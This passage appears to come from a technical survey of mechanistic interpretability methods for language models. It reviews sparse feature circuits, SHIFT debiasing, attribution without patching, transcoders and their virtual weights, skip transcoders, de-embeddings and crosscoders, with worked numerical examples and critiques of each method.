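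Faithfulness and completeness depend only on which nodes a graph includes, so two graphs with the same nodes would get the same scores even if their edges were completely different. The gradient estimate is therefore the only evidence for the individual edges.

### Removing an unwanted cue with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to change how a classifier behaves, in a procedure they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

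They computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's accuracy and inspected each feature by hand. They then ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
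|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining the classifier | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT used no balanced data but nearly matched a classifier trained on it. Marks and colleagues couldn't run SHIFT with neurons because almost none were interpretable.

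However, the task may be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique focused on the Pythia results, argues that features for specific tokens would be enough to pass this test and reports experiments in which SAEs weren't needed. The circuit supports this criticism, since many of its nodes simply detect gendered pronouns or names. Unlike deleting those words, though, SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody had thought to look for. According to the critique, later studies found promising results with similar methods on harder data, though still in fairly artificial settings.

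SHIFT also doesn't test the links between features. It uses the circuit only as a list of features that affect the output, so it would work equally well if the graph had no edges.

### Tracing contributions without patching

Another approach breaks an active feature's activation down into contributions from earlier features. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) developed it on a transformer with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained dictionaries on the embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs, which add up to the residual stream. They didn't train dictionaries on the stream because different layers would then have different sets of features, which can't be subtracted to find what a layer added.

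For attention, they hold fixed how much each token attends to every other. The attention output is then a linear function of the earlier features (with the normalisation step also treated as linear), so each feature's contribution is a simple product. An MLP is nonlinear, so they use an approximation. Many activation functions have the form $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ acts as a gate. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. He and colleagues fix each gate at its value on the current input. An earlier feature with activation $f_k$ and decoder vector $d_k$ then contributes

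$$e\cdot W_{out}\big[(W_{in}f_k d_k)\odot\sigma(W_{in}x)\big]$$

to a later MLP feature with encoder vector $e$, where $x$ is the MLP's input, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are its weights, and $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron.

Apart from biases and reconstruction errors, these contributions add up to the later feature's pre-activation. They measure how much each input directly contributes to the current activation, not the causal effect of removing that input. In the earlier example, the neuron is off and its gate is 0, so feature A contributes nothing through it, even though removing A would turn the neuron on. He and colleagues still consider it an advantage that the method doesn't intervene on the model, because an altered activation may be unlike any the model normally encounters, and other parts of the model may compensate for the change.

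*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to GPT-2 small, replacing the MLPs with transcoders so that the MLPs' nonlinearity doesn't need to be approximated. With attention held fixed, every link in the graph is linear. A feature's attribution score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the target with respect to that activation.

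Hierarchical Attribution prunes the graph during the backward pass rather than afterwards. Suppose feature U affects the target only through feature V. U contributes 3 to V, other features contribute −2.9, and V passes the remaining 0.1 to the target. With a threshold of 0.5, standard attribution drops V but keeps U, whose score is 3, even though U is no longer connected to the target. Hierarchical Attribution stops the gradient at V, so it drops U too. On 20 prompts, it consistently recovered more of the model's output than standard attribution for the same number of nodes.

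After pruning, the scores of the graph's starting nodes add up exactly to the target's activation in the pruned graph. Ge and colleagues can therefore evaluate a circuit without running the model again. But they remove all the reconstruction errors first, so an exact sum doesn't mean the graph reproduces the original model.

One of their circuits explains a layer-1 attention feature that is active inside square brackets. In the sequence "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature from layer 0 contributes 103% of the activation at "2" and 314% at "3". Contributions can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. Most of the negative contribution comes from a closing-bracket feature.

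In a second circuit, from a sentence where "WebM" occurs twice, a feature on the second "Web" predicts that "M" comes next. A layer-0 feature for "M" at the first occurrence provides 35% of that feature's activation, mostly through one attention head in layer 5. Because attention is held fixed, this shows what the head copied but not why it attended to the first "M". Ge and colleagues therefore break down the attention score separately, into contributions from pairs of features. The main pairs combine a feature for "Web" at the current token with one for "the previous token was Web" at the first "M".

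### How accurate are the estimates?

Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 relative-clause inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream, so they switched to integrated gradients. The comparison covers effects on the output, not on other features.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested the links between layers directly. Li ablated each active feature at 512 token positions, measured how the activations in the next layer's SAE changed, and compared the change with a gradient-based prediction. The prediction error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change.

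| SAE pair | Standard prediction | With features selected again |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The standard method does badly on TopK SAEs because it assumes that the same features stay active. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, ablating one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A feature's activation jumps from zero to near the cut-off when it enters the top $K$ and drops to zero when it leaves. Li's correction adds the predicted change to the pre-activation of every feature, including inactive ones, and then picks the top $K$ again. ReLU SAEs, which Marks and colleagues used, have no such jumps, so the standard prediction works much better on them.

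Better predictions of features didn't give better predictions of the output. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement by inserting the predicted layer-4 activations into the model. The average error in the difference between the two verbs' logits (their scores before conversion to probabilities) was 0.285 for the corrected version, 0.146 for the standard version and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features enter and leave the top $K$, the SAE's reconstruction changes by more than the model's real activation does. The reconstruction error normally cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the reconstruction error fixed, so the excess remained.

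The same problem affects tracing over several layers. When Li predicted the features at a middle layer, decoded them and used the result to predict the features at a third layer, the error was 0.884. Following the gradient through both layers without decoding in between reduced the error to 0.053. For links between neighbouring layers, the gradient may not save time. On a data-centre GPU, the corrected method took 10.3 milliseconds to predict the effects of 48 interventions that removed or weakened a feature at one position. Rerunning the next layer for each of them took 2.93 milliseconds.

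*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to the gradient estimate to account for how the gradient changes, but leaves the extra error from an SAE's ReLU or TopK step to future work. Li's results suggest that this step can be the main source of error, and no derivative at the starting point can detect a later jump.

### Larger models

According to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, the work on sparse feature circuits also used Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied prompts that show a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →".

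The original method didn't work without changes, so Kharlapenko and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in the prompt, such as inputs, arrows and outputs, and made one node for each combination of feature and role. They also changed the metric to score every answer except the first, because when they scored only the last answer, features relevant to the task often had strongly negative effects on the earlier examples.

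They found features that detect which task the examples show, and others, active mainly on the arrows, that carry it out. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features. Unlike a faithfulness score, this intervention tests a link between the two groups of features.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaces the ranking by gradient scores with a learned mask, which switches features on or off to find the smallest set that preserves performance. The post reports that the resulting circuits are smaller than those found by earlier methods and explain the model's behaviour better. But the mask finds only a circuit's nodes, not its links, because it doesn't measure how one feature affects another.

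### One input, an average or a rule?

The main objection to these graphs is that an edge describes an effect on one input, or the average effect over a set of inputs, not a general rule of the model. The slope between two features depends on which MLP neurons are on and where the attention heads attend, and both change with the text. If feature A raises feature B by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the average is zero and the edge disappears. If A raises B by 3 on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the others, the average is 0.3, although no single prompt shows an effect of that size.

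Marks and colleagues automatically grouped text into thousands of clusters, each meant to represent one behaviour, and built a circuit for each. In a cluster where the model predicts "to" before a verb, the averaged circuit combined two mechanisms, one for phrases such as "excited to" and the other for phrases such as "asked us to". They found that the mechanisms were separate only when they looked more closely at the features. Ge and colleagues compared two nearly identical prompts, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the version with the first two names swapped. The circuits differed in some details, although the answer to both prompts is "Mary".

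There is also some evidence that the circuits generalize. The agreement circuits remained faithful on sentences that Marks and colleagues hadn't used to find them, and the circuits for two sentence structures shared most of their features. But the held-out sentences followed the same templates, and the shared features don't show that the links between them are the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, recommends treating high attribution scores as a shortlist of candidate edges to check by patching or ablation. Even a successful check confirms an edge only for the inputs tested. Transcoders remove part of this dependence on the input by giving each link into an MLP feature a fixed weight.

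## Multiplying weights through transcoders

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced MLP blocks with transcoders so that they could link features in different layers by multiplying trained weights, without running the model on any text.

### Why an MLP makes the link depend on the input

Let A be an SAE feature at an MLP's input and B an SAE feature at its output. Each neuron $n$ in the MLP reads along a vector $w_n$ and writes along a vector $v_n$. If the neurons use ReLU, only the active ones carry a signal, so the slope from A to B is

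$$\sum_{n\ \text{active}} (w_n\cdot d_A)(v_n\cdot e_B).$$

Suppose only two neurons affect the slope from A to B, and that one contributes 2 and the other −1.5. The slope is then 2 when only the first neuron is active, −1.5 when only the second is, 0.5 when both are and 0 when neither is. A block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and their activation function bends gradually instead of switching on and off, so the slope can take almost any value in between.

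Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment showing that, on one input, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The experiment does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames ever fail to.

### How a transcoder replaces the block

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input $u$ and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues use ReLU and an L1 penalty, as in the earliest SAEs. If $f$ holds the feature activations and $TC(u)$ is the prediction, the loss is

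$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert MLP(u)-TC(u)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1 .$$

A transcoder feature therefore works like a small rule: when the stream contains the encoder vector's direction, add the decoder vector's direction.

An Anthropic update from January 2024 had already proposed the idea behind transcoders as "predicting future activations", and a public code repository offered "MLP stretchers", but neither included a detailed study of it. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders with 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 features for GPT-2 small. Training on 60 million tokens took between about half an hour (GPT-2 small) and 3.5 hours (Pythia-1.4B).

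The transcoder is still nonlinear because each feature has its own ReLU, but the ReLU is now applied after the encoder vector's dot product with the residual stream. Only the residual stream, which is additive, lies between an earlier feature's decoder vector and a later feature's encoder vector.

### Deriving the attribution

Take feature $j$ in the transcoder at layer $l'$. When it is active, its activation is $e_j\cdot u^{(l')}+b_j$. The input $u^{(l')}$ comes from the residual stream, which includes the output $m^{(l)}$ of every earlier MLP, so the MLP at layer $l$ contributes $e_j\cdot m^{(l)}$. Replacing that MLP's output with its transcoder's prediction splits the contribution into features:

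$$e_j\cdot m^{(l)}\approx\sum_i f_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)+b_{dec}\cdot e_j .$$

The contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is therefore

$$\underbrace{f_i}_{\text{depends on the input}}\times\underbrace{(d_i\cdot e_j)}_{\text{virtual weight}} .$$

The virtual weight is the same for every text. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers, so its transcoders define about 40 billion virtual weights. Some can be large by accident, linking features that are never active together.

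The formula holds normalisation fixed. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before every block by an amount that depends on the whole vector. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this step as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after normalisation. On a given token, the constant is the same for every earlier feature, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it does affect comparisons of contributions across tokens.

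The formula also covers only the direct path. Suppose feature A is at layer 2, C at layer 5 and B at layer 8, with virtual weights of 0.2 from A to B, 0.5 from A to C and 0.8 from C to B. If C stays inactive, raising A by 1 raises B by 0.2. If C is active, the same change also raises C by 0.5, which adds 0.4 to B, for a total of 0.6. A's total effect on B therefore depends on whether the text activates C, even though all three weights are constant.

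### A strong weight and a strong contribution

Consider a later feature for surnames with a bias of −1, and four earlier features that feed into it. The numbers are invented.

| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Activation on "Kowalski" | Contribution | Activation on "Johnston" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surnames | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| English surnames | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
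| Capitalised words | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Street names | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.4 |

Including the bias, the surname feature's activation is 4.7 on "Kowalski" and 3.2 on "Johnston". The Polish-surname feature has the largest virtual weight, but it contributes nothing on "Johnston" because it is inactive there. The feature for capitalised words has a ninth of that weight but contributes 2.0 because it is very active.

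The weights alone show that Polish and English surnames can each activate the later feature, which an experiment on one input does not establish. Measuring how often or how strongly either feature is active requires running the model on text.

### Going through attention heads

An attention head moves information between tokens. Its query and key weights determine how much each token attends to the others, and its output-value weights, $W_{OV}$, determine what it copies. If token $t$ attends to token $s$ with a score of $\alpha_{ts}$, the head adds $\alpha_{ts}W_{OV}\,x_s$ to the stream at $t$. A feature $i$ that is active at $s$ therefore contributes

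$$\alpha_{ts}\,f_i\,\big(d_i\cdot W_{OV}^{\top}e_j\big)$$

to feature $j$ at $t$. The part in brackets is again a fixed weight, this time for a path through one particular head. If it equals 0.5, the earlier feature has an activation of 10 and the attention score is 0.6, the contribution is 3.

The vector $W_{OV}^{\top}e_j$ can be treated as a new encoder vector that represents what the head must read from the earlier token to activate feature $j$. Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention score fixed, as Ge and colleagues do, so the formula misses any effect a feature has on where the head attends.

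### Searching for paths

To trace a feature back through several layers, Dunefsky and colleagues apply these formulas repeatedly:

1. Run the model on a prompt, store its activations and start from the target feature's encoder vector.
2. Compute how much every earlier transcoder feature at the same token, every attention head and the token embedding contribute along the current vector.
3. Keep the $N$ largest contributions and compute a new vector for each. For a current vector $v$, this is $(v\cdot d_c)\,e_c$ for a transcoder feature $c$ and $\alpha_{ts}W_{OV}^{\top}v$ for an attention head.
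4. Repeat from the new vectors, keeping the $N$ best paths at each length.
5. Merge the paths into a graph, adding up a node's attributions over all distinct paths that start there.

For example, suppose feature C has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to the target, so it contributes 2. An earlier feature A has an activation of 6 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to C. The path from A through C accounts for $6\times0.5\times0.5=1.5$ of those 2 units. Multiplying each activation by a gradient gives the same result, but this method also breaks it down into fixed weights.

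The search is greedy, so it can discard many small contributions that add up to a large one. As printed, the algorithm also keeps the largest contributions rather than the largest in absolute value, so a feature that suppresses the target, such as the one for street names in the table, would rarely appear in the graph.

### De-embeddings

The same multiplication works for tokens. If $W_E$ holds the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, the de-embedding of a feature is the vector

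$$W_E^{\top}e_j ,$$

which has one score for each token. The scores measure how much each token's embedding would directly contribute to the feature. For one layer-0 feature in GPT-2 small, the highest scores belonged to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames.

De-embeddings are most useful at layer 0, where the model has changed the embedding little. To interpret a feature in a later layer, Dunefsky and colleagues usually found the layer-0 features with the largest virtual weights to it, then looked at the de-embeddings of those features. This lets researchers guess what a layer-8 feature, for example, responds to without looking at any text.

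### Do transcoders cost anything compared with SAEs?

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the MLP's output with the transcoder's or the SAE's and measured how much the model's loss rose at different levels of sparsity. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. The comparison slightly favours transcoders, because the learning rate used for both was tuned only on transcoders.

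They also checked whether transcoder features are as easy to interpret as SAE features. A person looked at 50 random features from a Pythia-410M transcoder at layer 15 and 50 from an SAE at the same layer, shuffled and unlabeled. The SAE was trained on MLP inputs because a transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input, and the texts that activate a feature depend only on the encoder. The transcoder and SAE had similar sparsity and loss.

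| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Of these, responds to a token in any context | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of 41 to 38 could easily be chance with samples this small. The difference in the second row is larger and suggests that transcoder features depend on context more often. This is not purely an advantage for reading features from weights, because features that respond to one token are the easiest to recognise from a de-embedding.

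### Guessing a feature without seeing its texts

Interpretability researchers often look at the texts that activate a feature before they study its circuit, which can bias them towards finding a circuit that fits those texts. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what they responded to without reading any prompts. They could use weights, activations and circuits, but refer to tokens only by position.

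In the best-known case, feature 355 had an activation of 11.91 on token 37 of one hidden prompt. Two layer-0 features at that token contributed strongly, and both had de-embeddings consisting of semicolon variants. A layer-6 feature at the same token had large virtual weights from those two features, which also suggested a semicolon.

Paths through attention heads showed contributions from a feature for years at the previous token and a feature for opening brackets six tokens back. Between those tokens was a layer-6 feature whose strongest fixed links were to two layer-0 features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames. The pattern was an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. A second prompt gave a similar result and also revealed a feature for words such as "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer".

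The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, then looked at the texts. The strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which was also the first of the hidden prompts. Many examples had a comma before the year, although the circuit did not include one. Removing the comma from a test citation only reduced the activation from 12.48 to 12.13, so it was correct to omit the comma from the circuit.

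In that last test, replacing all the earlier MLPs with transcoders reduced the feature's activation to 4.86 with the comma and 4.91 without it. The transcoders preserved what the feature responds to but lost more than half of its activation.

The gap was bigger for the word "caught". In the original model, the feature had an activation of 19.97 on "He was caught" but only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.45 and 9.00. The feature responds to "caught" as a participle, rather than to past-tense synonyms of "catch" as the researchers had guessed, and the transcoders had mostly lost the distinction between the participle and the simple past.

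They rated five of the nine case studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one success, they correctly guessed that the feature is largely uninterpretable but sometimes responds to Cyrillic text. In one failure, they guessed phrases such as "with a total estimated" for a feature that responds to a broader local context. In the other, they guessed "biology" for a feature that responds to many scientific subjects. In seven of the nine, they also did not allow themselves to see which layer-0 features were active, because that information almost reveals the tokens.

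The case studies are a good test of whether the links help people predict when a feature will be active. They are weaker evidence that each link is causal, because the guesses were not checked by ablating the features along a path. A wrong link could also go unnoticed if the other links suggested the right answer.

### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this behaviour in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) and found that the layer 10 MLP plays an important part. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same task to compare transcoder features with neurons.

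The researchers ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit ending of the first year, and looked for the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. The path search traced these features to layer-0 features through head 1 of layer 9. The fixed weights alone showed the same connection, and the strongest links through that head came from layer-0 features with two-digit numbers among their top de-embeddings. This is unlikely to be chance, because the vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and only 100 two-digit numbers.

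Multiplying each feature's decoder vector by the model's output weights gives the feature's direct effect on the score of each year the model could output next. Three of the most variable features each responded to a range of years and raised the scores of the years that followed. This suggests a simple approximate mechanism in which a few features each cover part of the century.

They then kept only the $k$ most variable features and set the rest to zero, and did the same for neurons. The score was the total probability of later years minus the total probability of the same or earlier years:

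$$\sum_{y'>y}p_{y'}-\sum_{y'\le y}p_{y'} .$$

If the model gives a total probability of 0.9 to later years and 0.1 to the others, the score is 0.8. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than neurons. A few features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to reach the same level.

Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. Unlike the top three, this feature raises the scores of all years about equally. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the drop, but adding a constant to every year's score wouldn't change the probabilities within the set of years, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also plot the results without this "bad feature", but removing a feature because it lowers performance makes the result look better than the method alone would have achieved. Even the full transcoder doesn't match the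 original MLP on this task.

### Does a transcoder work like the MLP it replaces?

The virtual weights come from the transcoder, so they describe the model only as well as the transcoder approximates it. Dunefsky and colleagues say that transcoders are about as unfaithful as SAEs when measured by loss, and leave a closer comparison of the errors to later work. They also point out that their method doesn't explain attention patterns, and that a few case studies can't replace a systematic test.

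*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes to Chris Olah of Anthropic the warning that a transcoder with a low prediction error can still be using a different mechanism from the original model's, such as a shortcut or memorisation. One proposed remedy is to compare derivatives as well as outputs during training. This penalises a transcoder that gives the right output on the training texts but would respond differently to a small change in its input.

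*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the derivatives of transcoders and those of the MLPs they approximate, using six Gemma Scope transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below the MLP's own neurons. Transcoder features that closely resemble single neurons accounted for almost all of the similarity, while the remaining features accounted for only about 0.1 in most layers.

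This is a serious problem for circuit analysis, because the main reason to train a transcoder is to get features that single neurons don't provide. If a transcoder feature is nearly a copy of a neuron, its virtual weights are close to products of the model's own weights, which are available without any training. Checking matters most for the links of features that differ from neurons.

### Skip transcoders

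Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, changed the design to reduce the error. With 32 active features, a transcoder's response to small changes in its input can vary along at most 32 directions. An MLP can respond along many more. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a linear map that bypasses the features:

$$TC_{skip}(u)=W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,u+b_{enc})+W_{skip}\,u+b_{dec}.$$

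The table shows two of their measures. For the fuzzing score, a language model uses a feature's description to predict whether the highlighted tokens in a text activate the feature. The loss increase is how much the loss of the model being studied rises when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's.

| Model and active features | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, plain | Fuzzing, skip | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, plain | Loss increase, skip |
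|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Both kinds of transcoder had more interpretable features than SAEs by this measure, and the advantage was clearer than in the blind rating of 50 features. But the plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did, which conflicts with the earlier finding that transcoders are at least as good as SAEs. The two studies used different models, activation functions and amounts of training data. The plain transcoder's loss also rose unexpectedly when it was allowed more active features, which may indicate a training problem.

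Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to be better for finding circuits because of their lower error, but they didn't test this. The skip connection complicates the links between features. An earlier feature A can reach a later feature B through the linear map of a layer in between, with a weight of $e_B\cdot W_{skip}\,d_A$. This weight is also fixed, so the fixed and input-dependent factors can still be separated. But the signal passes through no feature in that layer, so nobody can look up what it represents. With ten layers in between, there are 1,024 such linear routes from A to B, counting the direct one.

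### Transcoders for cells and images

Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied the original method to a model based on Pythia-410M that reads lists of active genes and names the cell type. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features for each MLP, using data from human heart cells.

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders at once raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. The transcoders therefore recovered about 79% of the MLPs' reduction in loss. But the remaining increase of 2.15 cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to about 12% of its original value, so a circuit in these transcoders may differ considerably from the computation in the original model.

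Only 7 of 20 randomly chosen features consistently responded to a specific gene or gene family. Many of the others responded to fragments of gene names, such as a trailing "2", because the model uses a tokeniser made for ordinary language.

In the main example from Hosokawa and colleagues, the model correctly labelled a cell from the lining of an artery. They traced a strongly active feature in the last layer and found contributions from features for three genes, VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, all associated with this type of cell. The result is biologically plausible, but the full circuit was large and many of its features responded to the wording of the prompt. They picked the gene features by hand and report no ablation to check whether the label depended on them.

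Replacing every MLP doesn't always cause high error. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced all 12 MLPs of the image model CLIP with transcoders, and the model's accuracy at classifying icons without task-specific training fell from 74.3% to 72.9%. The modified model gave the same top answer as the original for 90.2% of images. Accuracy is less sensitive than loss, though, because a model can become much less confident in an answer without changing it.

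### Reading features from weights alone

Researchers might be able to use de-embeddings to describe features automatically. *Circuit Insights* (2025) presents a tool for this, WeightLens, which needs neither a dataset nor a language model to write the descriptions. However, it captures context-dependent features poorly and works only on transcoders. In the paper's experiments, descriptions from all methods, including the baselines, scored low on predicting a feature's effect on the output. One reason the paper gives is that transcoder features are highly redundant, so changing one has little effect.

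Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret ordinary SAE features similarly. They multiply a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings, the same calculation as a de-embedding, to predict which tokens activate it. They multiply its decoder vector by the model's output weights to predict which next tokens it promotes. These products link each feature to the model's inputs and outputs instead of to another feature, which avoids the problem of the MLP between two SAE features.

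A feature counts as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By the decoder measure, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualify on average, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In the 9B model, the share ranges from 50.5% with loose cut-offs to 10.0% with strict ones, but the pattern across layers hardly changes.

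In Llama 3.1 8B, the results depend on which vector one reads. By the encoder measure, semantic features are common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. By the decoder measure, there are almost none in the early layers, but more than half of the features qualify at the last layer. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Llama's use of separate weights for its input embeddings and its outputs, whereas Gemma uses the same weights for both. Someone who read only the decoder vectors would conclude that Llama's early features have no clear connection to tokens.

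The decoder predictions were tested by ablating about 50 to 100 semantic features at each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. Each ablation was compared with ablating a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. The semantic feature had the larger effect on its own top token in 88% to 100% of pairs. This is weak evidence, because there was no reason for the other feature to affect that token. Semantic features also changed the whole distribution of next tokens far more, which is more informative.

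### Predicting attention from weights

Liu and Deng also address attention patterns, which Dunefsky and colleagues hold fixed. For a feature $i$ at the token that is looking and a feature $j$ at the token being looked at, they compute a score for each head $h$ in the next layer:

$$s^{(h)}_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q^{(h)}d_i)\cdot(W_K^{(h)}d_j)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} ,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights and $d_{head}$ is the number of dimensions it uses. Multiplied by the activations of both features, this gives their joint contribution to the attention score, apart from normalisation. Such a link connects two features from the same dictionary at different tokens, so it can explain why a head attends to a token but doesn't trace a feature from one layer to the next.

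They use these scores to simulate how each feature would distribute its attention if every feature in the dictionary were a possible target. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten targets. Ablating these specialists typically changed the predicted head's attention about 100 times as much as ablating matched features did, with ratios ranging from 43 to 2,161 across layers. The experiment removed one feature at a time and measured the effect on the whole head, so it supports the choice of features and heads but doesn't test the score of any particular pair.

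By this standard, 53.8% of the features in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists, but only 9.8% in Llama. Liu and Deng suggest that part of the gap comes from dictionary size, since Llama's dictionary has 32,768 features and Gemma's has 16,384. If the larger dictionary splits one direction between two features, each gets only part of the original score and may miss the cut-off. Every feature also competes with the entire dictionary in the simulation, whereas only a few hundred features might be active in a real text.

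## Dictionaries trained to span layers

All the methods described so far start with separate dictionaries and then look for links between their features. Researchers can also link features across layers during training by using one dictionary for several layers. In a crosscoder, each feature has the same activation at every layer. In a multi-layer SAE, each feature has the same vectors at every layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to all later ones.

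### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as preliminary work in October 2024. Its encoder reads the residual stream at all layers together and computes one activation per feature for each token. Each layer has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's activation vector from the shared feature activations:

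$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^{(l)}_{enc}x^{(l)}+b_{enc}\Big),\qquad \hat x^{(l)}=W^{(l)}_{dec}f+b^{(l)}_{dec}.$$

A feature therefore has one decoder vector per layer, $d_i^{(l)}$. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and penalises each feature's activation in proportion to the sum of its decoder norms (the lengths of its decoder vectors):

$$\mathcal L=\sum_l\lVert x^{(l)}-\hat x^{(l)}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_l\lVert d^{(l)}_i\rVert .$$

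The form of the penalty affects how far features spread across layers. Suppose one feature has a decoder norm of 5 at a single layer, and another has norms of 3 and 4 at two layers. If the penalty treated each feature's decoder vectors as one long vector, both would have a length of 5 and receive the same penalty. Adding the norms gives 5 and 7, which penalizes the second feature more for spreading. A feature with large norms at many layers must therefore reduce the reconstruction error by enough to outweigh the extra penalty.

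Lindsey and colleagues used a feature's decoder norm at each layer to measure how strongly it is present there. They plotted the norms of 50 random features from a crosscoder trained on an 18-layer model. Most features peaked at one layer and were weaker in the layers before and after it. The drop was sometimes sudden, but many features kept a sizeable norm across most or all layers.

The norms come from the trained weights, so they describe the training text as a whole and can't show that a feature was present at layer 5 but gone by layer 9 on a particular token. A gradual rise in the norms could mean either that several layers compute the feature jointly or that one layer computes it and the next ones amplify it.

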